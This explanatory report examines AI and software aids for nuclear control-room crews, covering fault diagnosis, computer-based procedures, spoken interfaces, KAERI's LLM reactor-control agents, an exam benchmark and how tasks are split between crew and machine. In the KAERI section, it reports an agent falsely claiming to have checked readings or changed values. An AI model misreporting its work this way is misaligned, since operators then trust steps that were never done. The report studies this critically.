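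Updating the model can also hide a fault. If a pump wears out slowly, a model that keeps adjusting to the latest readings may treat the worn pump as normal, and the residual will never grow. Argonne says that PRO-AID calibrates its own parameters during operation, so its users need to know what limits that calibration.

### How a diagnosis goes wrong

Suppose that all three flow meters in the earlier example are correct, but somebody has left open a bypass pipe that carries 20 kilograms of water per second around the middle meter. The true flows at the meters are 500, 480 and 500. If the model doesn't include the bypass, the software will wrongly diagnose a fault in the middle meter, and averaging more readings will only increase its confidence in that diagnosis.

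A trained classifier has a similar weakness, because it normally has to choose one of the faults it learned. Designers can let it answer "unknown" instead. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) does this for machine bearings. Its classifier answers "unknown" when a case is too far from every known fault or isn't clearly closer to one than to another. The researchers trained it on single faults and counted combined faults as unknown. "Unknown" is less helpful than a diagnosis, but a nuclear crew can still act on it because symptom-based emergency procedures don't require a known cause.

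Physics-based software also has difficulty diagnosing several faults at once. Readings of 500, 480 and 500 also fit a leak after the first meter combined with a third meter that reads 20 too high. Software that assumes a single fault cannot find this explanation. Checking combinations soon takes much more computation, as 100 possible faults make 4,950 pairs. Ranking single faults above pairs is usually sensible, but it can mislead when one event damages several things, as a broken steam pipe might. The developers know about the problem. Idaho National Laboratory includes a scenario in which a valve sticks while a heat exchanger fouls, and EPRI's *Automatic Identification and Quantification of Simultaneous Faults through Digital Twin Fault Inference* describes a method that first measures deviations from a healthy plant and then works out which faults are active.

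Dropping a bad sensor can also make faults harder to diagnose. Without the middle meter, the software can still detect a disagreement between the other two, but it can't identify which is wrong. In the bypass case, it would discard the only meter that had detected the diverted water.

A language model could then give a convincing explanation for the wrong diagnosis. It could correctly point out that the middle meter disagrees with both of its neighbours, that the neighbours agree with each other, and that a leak would have lowered the third reading. Dave and colleagues suggest that operators can test a diagnosis by reasoning forward from the fault to the symptoms, but this false diagnosis would pass, because a faulty middle meter would produce the same readings. The explanation would be more useful if it also stated the assumption that no water bypasses the meter, since a field operator could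 then check the valve.

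## How does an assistant support procedures?

Once a crew knows what has probably gone wrong, it still has to find the right procedure, check each step against the plant and keep its place. Paper procedures make this harder. *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms* (Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe, 2015) describes operators flipping between sections of long documents that mostly don't apply to the task at hand. Operators can also miss a step when they return to a procedure after an interruption. A computer-based procedure shows the operating procedure on a screen and may also check plant data or carry out steps.

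### Three types of computer-based procedure

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) distinguished three types of computer-based procedure in the 2011 edition of its standard 1786. *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) describes the same three types in the 2022 edition. IEEE approved a new edition in February 2026 as a recommended practice, whereas the earlier editions were guides (IEEE, 2026).

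A Type 1 procedure is a page on a screen, with links between sections. A Type 2 procedure also displays live plant data within the steps, checks whether each step's conditions are met, and can link to controls on a separate system. A Type 3 procedure adds its own on-screen controls, called soft controls, and can carry out a sequence of steps when the operator orders it.

Suppose a charging pump, which feeds water into the reactor's cooling system, has stopped and the pressurizer level is falling. Under a hypothetical procedure, the operator must check that a standby pump's inlet valve is open, start that pump, and confirm that the flow has returned.

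| Part of the step | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry condition | The operator sees the alarm and opens the procedure | The screen also shows that the pump has stopped and the level is falling | As in Type 2 |
| Data check | The operator reads the valve position on the panel | The software reads the valve position and marks the check as met | As in Type 2 |
| Confirmation | The operator decides to go ahead | The operator reviews the software's result and accepts it | The operator accepts the result and orders the start |
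| Action | The operator starts the pump at the panel | The operator starts the pump at the panel or on a separate control screen | The software sends the start command |
| Verification | The operator reads the flow meter | The software compares the flow with the required value | As in Type 2, and an automatic sequence can pause here for the operator |
| Record | The operator's mark beside the step | The mark, and possibly the plant values at that moment | The mark, the values and the commands sent |

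With Type 1, the operator takes a reading and judges it. The biggest change for the operator with Type 2 is that the software makes this judgement first, and the operator can accept it without looking at the panel. Type 3 software also acts directly on the plant, so it is part of the control loop even though a person gives the order. Its sequences are fixed in advance, unlike the choices of a language-model agent that executes procedure steps.

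The guidance that Le Blanc and colleagues reviewed consistently advises against software that forces an operator into a particular procedure or path. For older American control rooms, they favour Type 2 because most of the controls are physical switches, which soft controls would only duplicate, and because utilities worried about the cost and risk of licensing software that can operate equipment. In a 2012 survey of fifteen people at six utilities, two thirds of the utilities had computerised procedures for the control room in their long-term plans. Only a fifth of the reasons they gave were about better human performance, while more were about managing and tracking the documents.

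Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer, developed the first such system for commercial nuclear plants. Its current version displays a flowchart of the procedure, a summary of the present step and the logic behind it. It also tracks six safety functions, such as core cooling. A Swiss plant used the original version for emergency procedures, and the Sanmen plant in China uses the newer one. Le Blanc and colleagues found no public reports of operating experience with either version. Adoption in the United States has been slow. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, 2026) states that only one American commercial plant uses digital procedures, but gives no source for the count.

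### The start-up procedure at Novovoronezh

Rosatom's operator support system at Novovoronezh includes interactive procedures. In 2019 the plant tested two of them, for start-up and shutdown. *Development and validation of the interactive unit start-up procedure* (Tuchkov, Povarov and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the test. Tuchkov is the engineer who called the wider system an exact digital copy of the unit. He and his co-authors work for the plant and for SNIIP Atom, which developed the software.

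The case for the software starts with the amount of information in a VVER-1200 control room. The plant's control system presents about 170,000 signals on more than 1,500 display pages, and the consoles have more than 700 alarms. An operator typically has a mouse and two screens, one of which is filled with graphs and passing alarms. The paper procedures have also grown, because their writers try to describe every possible failure.

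Start-up makes these problems worse. It can take several days, involves many systems, and is rare enough that operators get little practice outside the simulator. One person carries out each step of the paper programme and another supervises, but Tuchkov and colleagues say errors still happen.

The software, Kruiz, divides the start-up into stages and each stage into steps. At each step it gathers the relevant readings on one screen, compares them with the limits for that stage, and reports whether the equipment is ready for the next one. With the printed procedure, the operator must work this out from several display pages and the operating instructions for each system. Links in the Kruiz procedure open those instructions, the system displays, and graphs showing the permitted range. The paper describes no controls inside the procedure, so Kruiz appears to be Type 2.

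Several people can use Kruiz at once, each following the start-up from their own workstation and confirming the stages they are responsible for. The screen then shows who confirmed each stage and when. Tuchkov and colleagues say that this reduces the time staff spend communicating. That may also have a drawback, since a colleague who hears a step read aloud has a chance to catch a mistake. Le Blanc and colleagues summarize an earlier study that found a significant breakdown in crew communication with computer-based procedures.

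Kruiz also logs the operators' actions. The plant can use the log to find operator errors, correct inconsistencies in the paper procedure, and plan later start-ups using how long each stage actually took.

Citing a 1995 article by Mashin on the psychological problems of operator support, Tuchkov and colleagues warn that a highly automated procedure can detach operators from controlling the process and make them less critical. They say the difficulty is balancing automation with the operator's involvement. Requiring operators to confirm each stage keeps them involved to some extent, but confirming could become a routine click if the software has already collected the readings and marked the equipment as ready. The paper doesn't test how carefully the operators checked before they confirmed.

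For the 2019 validation, the plant installed the software at an extra workstation in the control room. Control-room staff used it while the real reactor went from cold shutdown to full power and back. The plant released these participants from their shifts, so they had no other duties during the test. They checked five things:

- whether the equipment status on the screen matched the real equipment
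- whether the instructions matched the plant's operating documents
- whether operators could record the actions they had taken
- whether the software correctly determined that the unit was ready for the next step
- whether the software ran stably

The participants recorded the inconsistencies they found and suggested improvements. After the unit connected to the grid, they rated the software's effect on information overload, its ease of use, and whether the plant could introduce it. Tuchkov and colleagues report that the software met its requirements, was easy to use, and reduced the time needed to process information and make decisions.

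The validation is good evidence that Kruiz can follow a real start-up. Real sensors, valves and delays test the software's connection to the plant in ways that a simulation might not. The claims about operators have much weaker support, because the paper doesn't give the number of participants, their scores, any measured times, or the number and kind of inconsistencies. The participants also rated the software "after taking into account the comments" they had made during the test, so they may have rated a corrected version, or the version they expected once the developers had fixed the problems.

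No comparison group carried out the same start-up on paper, so the validation can't show how much time the software saved or whether it prevented errors. Any time saving would also be hard to measure because the participants had nothing else to do, while a crew on shift has to divide its attention between the procedure and the plant. Nobody introduced faults either. Kruiz could correctly report that healthy equipment was ready at every stage and still miss a pump that wasn't, and the validation can't show whether an operator would notice the mistake or confirm the stage anyway. Testers can't safely introduce such faults during a real start-up, but they could in a full-scope simulator.

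### Choosing an abnormal procedure

Operators know in advance when they will need the procedure for starting up a reactor, but when something goes wrong, they first have to choose a procedure. Each abnormal procedure has entry conditions, such as an alarm, an equipment fault or a trend in a reading, and the crew has to recognise that the plant meets them.

The crew doesn't always need an exact diagnosis. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a coolant leak that raises the humidity and the sump water level inside the containment building. The procedure works even if nobody can tell which pipe is leaking.

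An assistant could compare plant data with the entry conditions of every procedure and list those that match. This needs no diagnosis, but the list might be long during an alarm flood. Alternatively, the assistant can diagnose the fault and look up the procedure for it in a table. That gives the crew a shorter answer, but it will be wrong if the diagnosis is wrong.

Idaho National Laboratory's Computerized Operator Support System uses a table. An earlier report, also titled *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013), describes the first version, which covers the system that controls the amount and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water. This version runs on a single display among the panels of a full-scope simulator. The display combines alarms, trend graphs, a diagram of the pipes and equipment, and computer-based procedures with a recommender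 that links them.

In one demonstration, water leaks from the loop that purifies the coolant. The recommender warns that the reactor is losing coolant. A progress bar shows that the diagnosis isn't finished, and a countdown shows the estimated time left before the reactor must shut down. The recommender then reports a 99.9% probability of a leak in the purification loop and advises the crew to enter abnormal procedure AOP-016. One button highlights the leak on the diagram, and another opens the procedure at its purpose and entry conditions.

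The operator can then carry out the steps at the ordinary panel, use soft controls to command one step at a time, or start an automatic sequence. The operator can interrupt and resume a sequence at any point, so this part of the system is Type 3. Afterwards the software checks whether the leak has stopped and suggests how to return to normal operation. An operator who disagrees with the recommendation can choose a procedure from a list instead.

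The 99.9% figure does not measure how well the software diagnoses faults, because in this version the simulator supplied the identity of the fault. The demonstration shows how a recommendation would reach the operator if the diagnosis were right. Thomas and colleagues planned to connect PRODIAG, an Argonne diagnosis program that uses the same conservation laws as PRO-AID. By 2015 the prototype had an overview screen and a direct link to the simulator, but its developers still listed full integration of the diagnosis as future work. *Computerized operator support system*, a paper on the second phase of development, describes a mathematical model of the cooling-water system that detects and diagnoses component faults. Experiments with crews came later.

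Thomas and colleagues require the operator to verify independently that the software has chosen the right procedure. This safeguard is sensible but takes time, and they designed the system for events that leave the crew little time. Opening the procedure at its entry conditions makes the check faster, because the operator can compare a few conditions with the panel instead of repeating the whole diagnosis.

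The laboratory also has Rancor, a simplified simulator of a small pressurised water reactor, for studying such designs. *Rancor Integrated Procedure System (RIPS)* (Boring, Lew and Ulrich, 2025) describes its procedure software, which can run all three IEEE types and imitate the appearance of different vendors' products. Researchers can write their own procedures for it, and it records each use of a procedure together with the state of the simulated plant. The software can also run alongside a full-scope training simulator, or with a virtual operator that imitates human performance. Hall and colleagues used Rancor to compare the three types in a small experiment with mostly novice participants.

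### When the procedure on the screen is wrong

Someone using paper procedures may pick up an old copy. A central computer system can give everyone the latest version, but the text and the underlying logic have to match. If engineers raise the minimum level in a tank from 30% to 35%, and a writer changes the sentence but not the automatic check, a level of 32% will be too low according to the text but marked as acceptable on the screen.

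Ulrich, Folk and colleagues converted three paper procedures for a test facility for very small reactors at Idaho National Laboratory. They found that existing review processes work well for changes in wording but can miss changes to the branching, the required inputs or the permissions of different users. If several procedures share a block of steps, one edit to the block can alter all of them. The team's solution was to keep a readable static copy alongside the version that runs. This copy has to show reviewers the logic as well as the words, and any change to the running version has to produce a new copy. The findings concern how to manage digital procedures, as the project did not test operators' performance with them.

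Even an up-to-date procedure can lead to the wrong branch if a reading is false. A Type 2 check that relied on the false relief-valve signal at Halden would have marked the wrong result as correct.

A person's wrong answer can have a similar effect. Idaho researchers replaced complicated "if/then" instructions for field workers with plain questions, such as which of two pumps the worker wants to start. The software then opens the matching path and marks the other as not applicable. Plant staff liked this, and it makes the instructions easier to follow, but if the worker answers wrongly, the software marks the correct steps as not applicable. Le Blanc and colleagues recommend letting operators look ahead at later steps and review earlier ones, which gives them a better chance of noticing that the path doesn't match the plant's condition.

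Sometimes no branch of a procedure leads where the crew needs to go. In the harder Halden scenario, which had no radiation signal, a Type 2 version of step 19 would have sent the crew onwards, as the paper version did. A table of faults has the same limit because it contains only the faults its developers entered.

The Idaho prototype has a partial solution. In its second demonstration, a charging pump stops and the software can't identify the cause, so it offers the response procedure for the alarm. When the pump fails to restart, the software activates the buttons for an unexpected result, and the operator can start another pump. This works because the operator can restore the flow without knowing why the first pump stopped. If the table has no response for a fault, the software should display a message to that effect instead of offering the nearest match. The crew can still shut down the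 reactor and turn to the symptom-based emergency procedures.

The display can also fail. A frozen screen is harder to notice than a blank one because it may still show plausible values. The Idaho prototype has a green circle that flashes continuously and stops if the software stops. However, the operator has to notice that the flashing has stopped, and the circle might keep flashing after plant data stops arriving unless the designers link it to the data feed.

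Le Blanc and colleagues require a backup, usually on paper, and a quick way to switch to it. To switch, the crew needs to know which steps it has finished, which branch it was on, and which conditions the software was monitoring. In a study they cite, crews moved from the screen to paper effectively. Switching would probably be harder in the middle of an automatic sequence, when the software may have opened one valve but not the next. The crew would then have to check equipment positions at the panel before choosing which step to continue from on paper.

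## Can operators use speech and gestures, and how reliable are the answers?

An operator busy at the panel can't easily type a question or search a procedure screen, but could ask for a value aloud. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has designed a spoken interface for this purpose and has used language models to run a simulated reactor. But five of its conference papers, published between October 2024 and May 2026, report no tests with speech or with licensed crews.

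### From a spoken question to an answer

Kim, Yeom and Yu (2024) describe the design in *Application of Large Language Model for Natural Language-based Human-System Interaction*. One program turns the operator's speech into text. A language model then interprets the request and selects a function, ordinary code that engineers have written in advance to read a value or operate a component. The function reads from the simulator or sends it a command. The reply appears on the screen, and another program reads it aloud.

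Suppose an operator asks, "What's the level in steam generator B, and is it above the limit in the procedure?" The assistant has to look up both the level and the limit, and it can make an error at every stage.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | The software writes down the question | It writes "D" instead of "B" |
| Interpretation | The model works out which measurement the operator means | It picks an instrument that covers a different range of levels |
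| Retrieval | The software finds the limit in the current procedure | It finds the limit in an old version or a similar procedure |
| Function call | An approved function reads the level | The model asks for the wrong instrument, or the function returns an old value |
| Reply | The model states the level and compares it with the limit | It says "below" when the level is above, or makes up a level without calling the function |
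| Read-back | The operator repeats the answer | The operator repeats a wrong value, or hears the value they expected |

The read-back comes from three-way communication, in which operators repeat and confirm what they tell each other. Kim and colleagues note that crews still have to do this in digital control rooms, even though each operator can call up the data.

With an assistant, this routine should catch many recognition errors. If the reply begins with "steam generator D" and the operator asked about a different one, the operator can stop and ask again. The assistant needs to name the component and the instrument, because "62%" alone would be equally plausible for either steam generator. But a read-back doesn't help much when the value is wrong, since an operator can repeat a made-up level perfectly. To catch that error, the operator has to check the panel, which removes some of the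 benefit of asking.

Kim and colleagues point out that speech lets operators use the system while their hands are occupied and hear an answer without facing the display. They also warn that noise could make the system unreliable. *Gestural and Touchscreen Interaction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives the same warning about industrial sites in general. A control room is usually much quieter than a factory floor, but a crew might most want help during an alarm flood, when alarms are sounding and several people are talking.

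An assistant that is always listening might also mistake the crew's instructions to each other for commands to itself, because both are phrased the same way. For example, it might respond when the supervisor tells an operator to start a pump. A button that the operator holds down while speaking to the assistant would prevent most such mistakes, but it would take up one hand.

Other nuclear work on speech is also at an early stage or has a narrower purpose. *A novel communication framework for reduction of staffs* (2024) presents a prototype that would take over some operators' tasks so that a control room needs fewer people. Segovia, Ramos and colleagues, in *Towards automatic inspection of nuclear fuel elements in spent fuel pools*, use an operator's microphone to pick up the identification codes of components in storage pools. That job is outside the control room, and a misheard code would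 cause an inventory error without operating any plant equipment.

### Gestures

No nuclear control room appears to take commands from gestures, though Idaho National Laboratory has worked on the idea. Crawford, Ulrich and Walker (2019) describe an interface that measures a user's finger lengths, joint positions and hand posture to interpret the user's movements.

Studies outside the nuclear industry show why control rooms might hesitate to use gesture or gaze control. In *How Do Users Interact with an Error-Prone In-Air Gesture Recognizer?* (2021), the software recognised 94% of gestures, below the 97% that the paper cites as the minimum for a useful system. About half the users reported high fatigue, and 57% found the downward gesture uncomfortable, perhaps because they were sitting down. In *Small Cues, Big Differences* (2025), people using augmented reality often activated items by accident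 when selecting by gaze. Pointing with the hand gave them better control but tired their arms.

Some accidental commands come from movements that look alike. *Designing a 3D Gestural Interface to Support User Interaction with Time-Oriented Data* (2023) reports that users reached out to touch a virtual button and the software registered the pointing hand as a command to travel through the scene. The users recovered quickly, but accidentally starting a pump could be harder to undo. A designer could let operators select a component by gesture and require an ordinary button to operate it, although they would then gain little from the gesture.

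*Gesture-based Human-Machine Interaction* (2022) notes that gestures can replace speech entirely in noisy places, but it questions the common claim that they are more natural than a keyboard or mouse. Protective gloves might hide the finger joints that the Idaho interface measures, and a breathing mask would muffle speech. Researchers don't seem to have tested either problem in a control room.

### KAERI's tests on a simulated small reactor

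KAERI's researchers use a training simulator that the International Atomic Energy Agency distributes. It represents a small pressurised water reactor with an electrical output of about 45 megawatts and simplifies most of the plant's systems. The research was prompted by small reactors because, Kim and colleagues say, most conventional plants have a crew of five for each reactor, and crews that size would be expensive at a site that needed many small reactors to match a conventional plant's power.

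For the 2024 interface, the researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 3 model further on public nuclear documents. They then typed requests in a fixed form, such as "read me the value of" followed by the name of a variable. The requests covered 56 variables and 14 components, and included commands to open valves and switch pumps on or off. The model handled every variable and component correctly. It could therefore match a clear request to the right function, but the test excluded the difficulties that speech would bring, such as unfinished sentences and wrong words. The researchers had not yet connected the speech programs.

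The next system was an agent, a language model that calls functions repeatedly to carry out a longer task. Lee, Kim and Yu (2025), in *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, compared it with a person in bringing the reactor to 8% power, which involves withdrawing control rods and diluting the boron in the coolant without letting the power rise too fast. Each did this ten times. The agent was 7.15% faster on average and took about 1,500 seconds every time, while the person took between about 1,500 and 1,700. But the researchers had already programmed the heat-up as a function that one command could start, so the steady timing may come more from ordinary code than from the language model. They don't say whether the person was a trained operator.

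In a second test, the agent followed a written procedure for lowering the power to 90% and raising it again, and asked the user to confirm each step. It occasionally reported that it had checked a variable or changed a value when it had not. When the user explicitly told it to repeat the step, it did. These false reports are probably the most important result in the paper, because the user had to notice them before the step could be repeated. Lee and colleagues don't say how often they occurred.

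A third test combined the agent with a separate diagnostic model. The researchers introduced a break in a steam line and told the agent to cool the reactor if it expected a shutdown. The agent identified a fault and started the cooldown. The cooldown didn't succeed, which the researchers attribute to the simulator. The diagnostic model recognised a healthy reactor 98.42% of the time, so it would report a fault in about one of every 63 checks of a healthy plant. Under the same instruction, such an error could lead the agent to start an unnecessary cooldown.

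By October 2025 the institute had an agent that could report a problem without being asked. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes a system in which fixed rules trigger an alert when a control rod is too low or the power reaches 100%. GPT-4o then summarises the problem, proposes a plan and waits for approval. The researchers tested each condition ten times, and the agent succeeded in all 20 runs. The tasks were easy, as each involved one limit and an obvious remedy. The software closed an incident without a dedicated check that the readings had returned to normal, so a command that had no effect might have counted as a success.

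This design would be riskier if operators spoke to it. The agent asks for approval when an alert has prompted the plan, but it carries out an operator's own request directly, so a misheard request could become an action. A language model also decides whether the operator's reply means yes, no or a question, and it could misinterpret the reply. A button would be safer for final approval.

### One agent or three?

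KAERI's largest test also had its least favorable results. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could shut the simulated reactor down and restart it to full power, a scenario of 26 steps and 66 actions. In one version, a single agent looked up the procedure, planned the actions and sent the commands. In the other, a Planner drafted the actions, a Leader approved or rejected them, and an Executor carried them out. All three roles used GPT-4o. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

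The single agent had a completion rate of 66.12%, and the three-agent version had a rate of 78.46%. The three agents shared what they had looked up, so they searched the procedures about 12 times per run, compared with 61 for the single agent. The three-agent version cost 33 cents per run, compared with 21 cents for the single agent, and both took less than four minutes.

The completion rates are hard to interpret because Cha and colleagues define them as the percentage of scenarios completed successfully, but 100 runs can't produce a rate of 66.12%. The figures may instead be the average share of steps or actions completed. In that case, the share of runs completed in full could be no higher than the published rates and might be much lower. If the rates do represent completed runs, the difference between the two versions is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero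 to 25 percentage points.

The errors were concentrated in steps 14 to 26, when the agent was restarting the nuclear reaction and raising the power. These steps depend heavily on one another, and as the conversation grew, the single agent effectively lost limits it had looked up earlier. In the three-agent version, the Leader stopped wrong proposals before they reached the simulator, but sometimes the Planner couldn't produce an acceptable plan and the run stalled. Stalling is usually better than a wrong action, but in a real plant it would force the crew to take over the reactor partway through a restart.

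The institute had reported much better results on shorter tasks. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, tested whether a single agent could correct an abnormal boron concentration and write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. Slides by Cha (2026), with the same title as the comparison, list success rates of 96.67% and 100% for this earlier agent but not the number of runs. The longer restart seems a better test of whether an agent can keep track of a procedure. The restart test used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer models might do considerably better.

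### Fabricated values, steps and actions

The 2025 agent's reports of checks it had not made are what researchers usually call hallucinations, meaning plausible but false content. A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it. After an instruction to check the boron concentration, a likely reply is that the concentration has been checked, and this reply looks the same whether or not the model has called the function that reads it.

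This kind of fabrication is especially problematic in a procedure, because a false report would mark a step as finished when nobody had done it. If the step was to open a valve, the operator might continue to later steps believing water was flowing when it wasn't.

Retrieval can reduce fabrication about what a procedure says, but the procedure's text doesn't show whether a valve has moved. When ordinary software can report a fact, it is safer to use that software than the language model. A function can display a reading directly, with the instrument's name and the time. Software can also wait to mark a step as finished until the command has been sent and the instrument shows the expected change. The model can then explain the result, much as GPT-4 explains the diagnoses that PRO-AID makes with equations.

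Before each action, another KAERI design, described in *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026), checks first whether the equipment works and then whether the step is safe. The safety check combines written rules, such as a limit on core temperature, with a language model's judgement of the whole sequence. If a step fails either check, the software replaces it or adds steps before it, and then checks the revised plan.

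The researchers demonstrated this with three scenarios, one in which every check passed and one for each type of failure, but reported no success rates. A weakness of the design is that the language model writes the replacement step itself if the manuals contain nothing relevant. The written rules could still block a step that would exceed a limit, but a harmless-looking step that doesn't work might pass both checks, and the crew would have no procedure to compare it with.

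### How small errors add up

If an assistant gets each step of a 20-step procedure right with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps, the probability that it gets them all right is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About one run in three would therefore contain at least one error. Errors accumulate in the same way within a spoken request, where six stages that each work 98% of the time give a correct result only 89% of the time.

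Checking each step can greatly improve this if the checker catches the assistant's errors and someone then corrects them. The following figures assume that the checker never rejects a correct step.

| Check on each step | Steps still wrong | All 20 steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 67% |
| Catches half of the errors | 1% | 82% |
| Catches 90% of the errors | 0.2% | 96% |
| Misses half of the errors entirely and catches 90% of the rest | 1.1% | 80% |

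The last row represents a checker that shares some of the assistant's weaknesses. If both read the same outdated procedure, they will probably agree on the wrong action. The Leader in KAERI's three-agent system could have this problem because it was the same model as the Planner and used the same information. A human checker who sees only the assistant's summary may not be very independent either. A fixed rule or a separate instrument should be more independent, since it tends to fail for different reasons.

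Real checkers also reject some correct steps. If a checker rejected 1% of correct steps and nobody overruled it, about 18% of otherwise perfect 20-step runs would stop early. KAERI's stalled runs show that a checker can prevent a wrong action and still leave the task unfinished.

Errors in different steps may also depend on each other. At 98% accuracy per step, 100 runs of 20 steps contain 40 wrong steps on average. If the errors are independent, they affect about 33 runs. If they were clustered as tightly as possible, two runs would have every step wrong and the other 98 would have no errors. The 98% success rate would look excellent, but each of the two failures would be far worse than a run with one mistake. Milder clustering could easily happen in a plant, where misreading one valve position might make the next five steps wrong.

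If KAERI's 66.12% is indeed the share of runs completed, the average reliability of each of the 26 steps was about 98.4%. For the three-agent version, which scored 78.46%, it was about 99.1%. These averages can't predict the result for another procedure, because the failures were concentrated in the second half of this one.

### The reactor operator examination

Another way to measure a model's reliability is to give it an examination that people have to pass. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which tested future operators on components, reactor physics and thermodynamics. Each examination had 50 multiple-choice questions with four options and a pass mark of 80%. The NRC held the last one in 2021 and discontinued the programme in 2022.

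The researchers used the exam papers from every March sitting between 2015 and 2021, seven for each of the two main American reactor types. After excluding three deleted questions, they had 697. They tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model that can read images as well as text and run on one workstation without a network connection. They chose it because plants often can't send their data to an outside company. The scores therefore don't measure what the largest commercial models could do.

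The researchers tried to improve the model in two ways. Retrieval gave it relevant passages from US Department of Energy handbooks along with each question. Fine-tuning trained it further on 3,577 other examination questions, for which a stronger model had written explanations. The ranges below come from two methods of dividing the handbooks into passages.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed, of 14 |
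| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 51.9% | 0 |
| Original with retrieval | 62.3–64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 77.6–79.8% | 5–8 |
| Fine-tuned with handbook passages beside the questions, with retrieval | 75.5–77.5% | 4–5 |

Fine-tuning helped much more than retrieval, which added only two to four points once the model had been fine-tuned on the other questions. The best version scored close to the pass mark overall but passed only eight exam papers. Hwang and colleagues note that nobody would call a human candidate with that record reliably qualified.

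Some training questions closely resembled test questions, even after the researchers had removed exact copies. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result. When they left out 93 test questions that might overlap, the best score only changed from 79.77% to 79.80%.

The best version still got one question in five wrong. It correctly answered 68.4% of the 136 questions that included a figure, compared with 82.5% of the text-only questions. The original model had scored 71.3% on the questions with figures, so the training that greatly improved its answers to text-only questions didn't help with figures and may have done some harm. Many of the questions with figures depend on diagrams of pipes and instruments, which operators also use.

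The best version also had trouble with one exam paper, from 2015. It scored 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model scored about four points below its own. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered the paper's subjects poorly. A plant could have the same problem if it trained an assistant on documents with little information about a particular system. The researchers didn't measure whether the model became less confident on such questions, so it is unclear whether an operator would get any warning.

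Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model would perform as part of a crew. An examination question includes the relevant facts and four answers, one of which is always right. The crews in the harder Halden scenario had to decide which readings mattered while the plant kept changing. Unlike in an examination, a wrong action in a control room can also change the conditions for every later step.

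The examination left out each plant's own systems and emergency procedures, which is why human candidates also have to pass a site-specific written examination and an operating test. It also didn't test teamwork, although operators have to report changes, repeat instructions, and speak up when a supervisor seems to have misunderstood something. The scoring ignored the model's reasoning, so a correct multiple-choice answer with a false explanation earned full marks, even though the explanation could mislead a crew that acted on it.

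A model with a low examination score may still be useful for some jobs in the control room. An assistant that only finds the right instrument and displays its reading needs very little knowledge of thermodynamics, but it must recognise the operator's words, choose the correct function and avoid inventing a value. The examination measured none of these abilities.

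## Who decides, the crew or the assistant?

Even a model that passed every examination would need a defined job in the control room. Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. American guidance for reviewing nuclear plants also allows people and machines to share a task, according to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025). The classic tool is the Fitts List of 1951, which lists what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. It gives little help when both can do a task, which happens more often as software improves.

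### Four stages of controlling a water level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, PRO-AID mainly automates the analysis, while an emergency shutdown system performs all four stages by itself.

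Suppose a crew is raising power after a shutdown and controlling the water level in a steam generator by hand. At normal power, an ordinary automatic controller usually does this. The level should be 50%, but it has fallen to 44% and is dropping by two points a minute. The reactor shuts down automatically at 20%, so the crew has 12 minutes to correct the level at this rate. The remedy is to open the feedwater valve from 30% to 35%. These numbers are invented.

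When steam flow rises, the pressure falls and the bubbles in the water expand, so the level can rise briefly while the vessel is losing water. Cold feedwater can make the level fall at first. An operator who watches only the level may therefore move the valve the wrong way, so operators also need to compare the steam and feedwater flows.

| Stage | Display | Recommend | Act after consent | Act unless vetoed |
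| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquire information | Software shows the level and both flows | Same | Same | Same |
| Analyse it | Operator works out that more water is leaving than entering | Software works this out | Software works this out | Software works this out |
| Choose an action | Operator chooses a valve position | Software suggests 35%, operator decides | Software suggests 35%, operator approves or refuses | Software chooses 35%, operator has 30 seconds to cancel |
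| Carry it out | Operator moves the valve | Operator moves the valve | Software moves the valve after approval | Software moves the valve after 30 seconds |
| If the operator doesn't respond | Valve stays at 30% | Valve stays at 30% | Valve stays at 30% | Valve opens to 35% |

Real operators don't always work through the stages in order. They might open the valve slightly to see whether the level reading responds, which makes the action part of the analysis. In their reply to a commentary by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are still a clear way to describe what the software does.

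### Consent or veto

The choice between consent and veto depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm. Suppose 2% of the changes the assistant proposes are wrong and a busy operator fails to answer 5% of its proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, a system that needs consent would fail to make 49 correct changes. A system that acts unless vetoed would make one wrong change because nobody answered. Veto is the better choice here unless a wrong change is more than 49 times as harmful as a missed one.

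This calculation assumes that operators judge correctly whenever they answer, and that they are no more likely to miss a message when the advice is wrong. The ratio of 49 to one depends only on how often the assistant is wrong. If a confusing event raised its error rate to 20%, the ratio would fall to four to one, so a design that works well in routine operation could be the wrong one in an emergency.

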